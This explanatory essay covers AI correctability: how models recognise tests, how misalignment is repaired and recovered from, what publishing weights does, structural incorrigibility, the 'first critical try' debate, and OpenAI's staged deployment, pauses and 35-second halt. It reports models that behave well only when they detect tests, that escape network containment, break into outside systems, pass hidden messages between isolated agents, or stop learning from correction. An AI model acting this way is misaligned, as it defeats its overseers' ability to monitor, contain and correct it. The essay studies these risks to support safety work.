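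A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, and that the model turned out to have become much better at noticing tests. This explanation is compatible with the one Kutasov and colleagues give, because training on test-like situations could also teach a model what tests look like.

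Evidence from 2026 on how well repairs carry over is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations and on larger models. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks already measured these failures. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training of Anthropic's own models "often generalizes poorly", and that work on Claude's character tends to affect its conduct only in a limited range of situations.

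Looking inside a model could reveal problems that tests of its answers miss. Wang and colleagues found that the feature for malicious characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. The same check could reveal problems that remain after a repair. However, Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and Rao and colleagues found that another proposed internal sign, a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, did not reliably accompany misbehaviour.

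Such methods are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what it does write may leave out what led to an action.

### Which losses are recoverable

Whether a model's safety can return depends on what was lost and what the developer has kept:

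| What was lost | What can restore it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A safe tendency, through a known training run | Weights from before the run | The memory, tools and instructions are also free of the fault |
| A safe tendency, with no usable checkpoint | Retraining | Tests unlike the retraining data confirm the result |
| A safe tendency, through misleading memories | Removing those memories | The operator can find every copy |
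| The interests of people harmed in the meantime | Nothing done to the model | Compensation may help, depending on the harm |

The first three losses can be reversed only while the model still responds to correction and the operator controls every copy in use. The operator loses that control once others have downloaded the weights. The evidence that retraining restores safe behaviour comes mainly from experiments in which researchers deliberately caused the misbehaviour with a small, identifiable data set. Developers should be less confident that retraining will fix a fault that built up during months of varied training.

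Relying on restoration is a form of nonmasking tolerance, which accepts temporary safety violations. How much harm the model does in the meantime depends on how many requests it handles, how often it misbehaves and how long the developer takes to notice and repair the fault. If the developer of the health model had first given the update to 1% of users, the expected number of dangerous answers after three days would have been 3 instead of 300. A gradual release protects less well against an agent with access to the only copy of a company's data, since one bad action could destroy the data.

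## What happens when the ability to correct a system is lost

Every method of restoring a model, from reloading old weights to deleting bad memories, requires someone who can still reach the system and change it. In November 1982, NASA lost that ability with its Viking 1 Mars lander. Controllers sent it new battery-charging software, which overwrote the data the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. Engineers knew roughly what had gone wrong, but they tried for four months to make contact and failed, so they could not fix this fault or any that developed later.

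### Recoverable by whom?

In the theory of fault tolerance, a corrector is a component that restores a condition when it fails. People and institutions can do the same job from outside. Let R(c) be the set of failures that a corrector c can repair, whether c is a program, a company or a regulator. A failure is *recoverable relative to c* if it belongs to R(c). With correctors c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the recoverable failures are

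R(c₁) ∪ R(c₂) ∪ … ∪ R(cₙ)

If the only party able to repair a failure disappears, that failure becomes permanent. PocketOS could not recover its deleted database on its own, but Railway could. If Railway had gone out of business that Friday, the same nine-second command would have permanently destroyed three months of data.

Losing the ability to correct a system also means that faults nobody has discovered yet can't be fixed when they are found. If nobody had been able to replace the faulty health model and people had gone on using it for a year, it would have given 36,500 dangerous answers instead of 300. Any other fault in the model would have lasted just as long.

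The ability to correct a system is special among safety properties because it affects whether other failures can be undone. The rule "at every moment, an authorised person can halt the system and replace its software" limits how many of those failures are permanent, although it does not rule out any particular harm. Keeping this ability, like leaving a forest standing, is most valuable when people expect to learn something later that would change their decision.

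Losing one way to correct a system need not be permanent, since another may be able to restore it, as a locksmith can replace a lost key. Designers should therefore provide several ways to correct a system that are unlikely to fail together. But each one also creates a new way to attack it. For example, anyone who can replace a train's software can also sabotage the train.

### Hosted models and published weights

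A developer that *hosts* a model runs it on computers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

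The withdrawal took effect almost at once. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 6:57 pm Pacific time, but at 6:59 the script received an error indicating that the model was unavailable.

Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government had lifted the controls after the company agreed to additional safeguards, as *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports. The withdrawal was therefore reversible too, but it could not take back anything the models had already written for users. Cody also points out that comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

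Nobody can withdraw a model in this way once its developer has published the weights. In a Tech Policy Press article, the AI reporter Tony Peng says people around the world share published weights "in minutes". The developer can release a corrected version, but users may keep the old one. If the health model's weights had been published, the developer could have fixed its own copy in three days while thousands of others stayed unchanged.

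Other parties may still be able to partly correct a fault in published weights. Companies that host copies can remove them, and Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Neither measure can reach a copy on a private computer.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights therefore has to make its corrections beforehand, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Users can still train the published model on that material. In response to a similar objection, Tech Policy Press argues that developers shouldn't leave out safety features just because users can remove them, especially since people can also remove them from closed models by fine-tuning.

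#### When users do not want a model to be withdrawn

Some users benefit from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues that organisations should control their own infrastructure and data instead of depending on a handful of providers. Fable 5's customers lost a working tool within a minute because of a dispute they had no part in. A company running its own copy of a published model does not face that risk.

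The June order also shows why people may distrust whoever has the power to correct a system. The law professor Rozenshtein calls it a "standardless export letter" that relied on contested technical facts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, but that there should be protection against arbitrary decisions. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, leaving it unclear which models the framework covers.

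According to dri.es, the two sides of the debate over open weights disagree mainly about when the risks justify restricting a release, and less about whether open weights can create risks. Amodei has described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. The ability to recall a model matters most when the model's possible harms are severe and poorly understood. For a small model that translates menus, it may matter less than independence from the provider. When the risks are uncertain, a developer can host a model on its own servers first and publish the weights later, but it cannot withdraw the weights once they are published.

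### A learner that corrections no longer change

Someone may have full access to a system and still be unable to teach it. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) describe how this can happen with agents that modify how they learn. They call an agent *teachable* if, after any self-modifications its safeguards allow, it can still take in new information from people and change its decisions accordingly. *Structural incorrigibility* is the loss of this ability through changes in the agent's structure, and it can occur even if the agent does not want to resist correction.

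Wang and colleagues describe three ways it could happen:

- The agent stops representing a concept, such as deception, because the concept does not help it earn reward. It then treats each correction about deception as an isolated exception.
- The agent changes its learning rule so that rewards still affect it but human corrections affect it less and less.
- The agent changes how it decides which modifications to accept, and rejects those that would make it teachable again.

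Suppose an agent halves the weight it gives to human corrections each time it modifies itself. After ten modifications, a correction has 1/1,024 of its original effect, so a lesson that used to take 100 examples takes about 100,000. If the weight reaches zero, no number of examples will teach the agent the lesson. During all of this, the agent may keep doing its job well and passing familiar safety tests.

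In experiments, retraining could restore most of the safe behaviour of misaligned models. But the researchers controlled the learning rule, so the results do not show what would happen if a model could change that rule.

#### What supports the hypothesis

Wang and colleagues propose structural incorrigibility as a hypothesis and report one small experiment. They trained one version of a simple classifier on artificial data up to a fixed limit and another well past it, then applied the same correction to both.

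| Measure | Stopped at the limit | Trained past it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Gap between test and training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Improvement after the correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

The averages fit the hypothesis, since accuracy hardly changed while the effect of the correction fell by about 12%. But the differences are smaller than the reported ranges, so they may be due to chance. The classifier also never modified its own learning rule and only trained for longer.

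Research on *loss of plasticity*, in which neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn new things, provides better evidence for part of the hypothesis. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Networks kept their ability to learn if the training procedure continually reset a small fraction of little-used units.

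This shows that a network can become harder to teach without anyone intending it, and that an outside procedure can prevent the loss. It is still a conjecture that agents will choose modifications that make them less teachable. Wang and colleagues argue that they might, because corrections can reduce the reward an agent expects. The "point of no return" is also a conjecture, and whether one exists depends on who is making the correction. A teacher cannot correct an agent that no longer learns from feedback, but a developer who has kept an earlier copy can still reload it.

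#### Testing whether an agent can still learn

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a self-modification only if it preserves both the agent's performance and its teachability. A developer could test this by applying the modification to a copy, giving the copy a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. The test has to compare the copy with the original agent, not just with the latest version. If each modification removes 1% of the agent's remaining teachability, each loss is small, but only about 37% is left after 100 modifications.

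The agent must not be able to rewrite the test or skip it, so the developer has to run it from outside the agent. Keeping an agent teachable may also make it slower or less capable. Wang and colleagues accept this tradeoff for high-stakes systems and compare it to a car keeping its braking distance.

### The first critical try

Some researchers fear that a very capable AI system could deprive people of every means of correcting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), argued that developers would have to align such a system on the "first critical try". A system is *aligned* if its goals are compatible with what people want. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has six steps:

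1. Above some level of capability, an AI system could permanently prevent people from correcting it.
2. A misaligned system above that level would do so, with catastrophic results.
3. Somebody will run a system above that level.
4. So the first such system has to be aligned, because nobody would get a second try.
5. Alignment methods that work on weaker systems will probably fail above that level.
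6. So the first such system will probably cause a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but have to rely on once it is out of reach.

Step 4 follows from the first three, but it does not make failure likely. Engineers usually get a bridge right on the first try because they understand the forces on it and have built similar ones. The pessimism in step 6 comes from step 5.

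Every later system above that level also has to be aligned, not only the first. If developers run ten such systems and each independently has a 98% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are aligned is about 82%. The risk would be lower if the first aligned systems helped people align or contain the rest.

#### Would capability grow gradually?

Critics of the book have focused on how suddenly systems would cross the level in step 1. Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, that the book relies on a sudden surge in capability without adequately defending it. The philosopher William MacAskill raised a similar objection in *A short review of the argument in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). If progress is gradual, the first system able to escape correction will be only slightly more capable than systems that developers have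 already studied.

Max Harms, a researcher at Soares's institute, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument does not depend on a sudden surge. However slowly capability grows, some system will be the first that could succeed.

Harms is right about step 4, but gradual growth still weakens step 5, because methods that work on one system are more likely to work on a similar one. It weakens step 5 less if a small increase in capability can cause a large change in behaviour. For example, a system might behave well while it expects its developers to catch any misbehaviour, then misbehave once it expects to succeed.

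Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that before any AI can decisively overpower humanity, other AI systems will probably have transformed research and development. People would then have much better tools for correcting a dangerous system. This argument holds only if those other systems are trustworthy. If developers trained them all in the same way, they might share a flaw, as redundant computers can.

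#### Might a failure stay correctable?

Step 2 assumes that a misaligned system that tries to escape correction will succeed. But there may first be systems with only a small chance of succeeding, and if one of them tried and failed, its developers could learn from the attempt.

Suppose six generations of misaligned systems each make one attempt to escape, and their chances of escaping permanently are 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. If developers find and fix the underlying cause after the first failed attempt, the total risk is 2%. If they only block the method each system used, the chance that at least one escapes rises to about 92%.

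Defenders of the argument can answer that a capable system would wait until its chances were good, so developers would have no early attempts to learn from. But waiting is risky for the system, since its developers may retrain or replace it first.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives each side some support. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises the company's account. During a test of hacking skills, an OpenAI model got round the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also used an internal software service to pass messages between agents meant to be isolated from one another. On 4 July that service became unstable and stopped, and the next day OpenAI began to treat the events as a security incident.

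OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and strengthened its requirements for training, testing and release. The failure was therefore serious but correctable, as the critics expect. But in September another model found a different way onto the internet, which suggests the first repairs had not removed the general problem. According to 日本時事新聞, neither incident involved a model trying to stop its developers from shutting it down, so both are weak evidence about a system that would try to do so.

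#### Can weaker systems teach enough?

Christiano accepts that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn about alignment beforehand by creating small-scale versions of alignment failures and experimenting to see which methods work. Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems provide information. They disagree about how well that information will apply to dangerous systems, since some problems may not appear until a system is capable enough to cause them.

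Experiments on today's models have not settled what happens when a system can no longer be corrected. The benefits of Anthropic's training on ethical advice carried over to very different situations, but Anthropic could still correct the models it tested.

Testing a safety method on weaker systems gives limited assurance that it will work above the critical level. Suppose tests show with 99.9% certainty that a method works on weaker systems. Suppose also that a method that works on weaker systems has an 80% chance of working above the critical level. The chance of success is then about 80%, and further tests on weaker systems will hardly raise it unless they also show that the method carries over.

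Christiano thinks that needing to succeed on the first critical try makes the institutional problem much harder but affects the scientific problem less. Developers don't have to understand alignment before they build a more capable system, so they can ignore warning signs from weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make step 3 false through an international ban on building superintelligent AI.

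### Staged deployment and pauses in training

Developers can make it less likely that they will lose control of a system by giving it access to the world in stages and stopping when something goes wrong. OpenAI set out its version of this approach in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage:

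| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for ordinary work | The internet, staff messages, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | A much wider range of tasks and environments | Alignment, misuse filters and later investigation |

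According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI isolates models during research because it cannot yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Before a model leaves isolation, the company tests for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. It also replays records of employees' coding work to see how the new model would have behaved.

#### The September pause

On 20 September 2026, an agent working on a training task that involved searching for information found a gap in the restrictions on DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the company took 2.5 hours to stop the job, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

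OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*. Heath (2026) reported in *Time*'s *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the first pause, in August, followed the July escape.

During the September pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

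#### Halting within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt any model in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt acts on the computers running the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a program. Model output also stops if the central system itself goes down. This makes the system fail-safe, like the air brake on a train, because a halted training run is normally a safe state.

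The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, not from the start of the misbehaviour. In the September incident, detection alone could have taken up to 15 minutes. OpenAI now halts a job automatically when its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes the wait for a person, but detection still takes time.

A large group of agents can take many actions in even 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions between the order to stop and the halt. Over 2.5 hours, they would take 18 million.

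#### Who decides when to continue

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

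The pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop in response to a warning, which partly answers Christiano's worry about institutions. But OpenAI decided for itself when its new safeguards were good enough to resume, and its pause did not bind its competitors.

Halting a model also corrects less at each later stage. Stopping an isolated training run ends nearly all of its effects. A model in internal use may already have changed the company's source code, and one in public use may have acted in thousands of customers' systems. The reviews therefore have to come before each stage begins. If the company publishes the weights, it can no longer halt the model.
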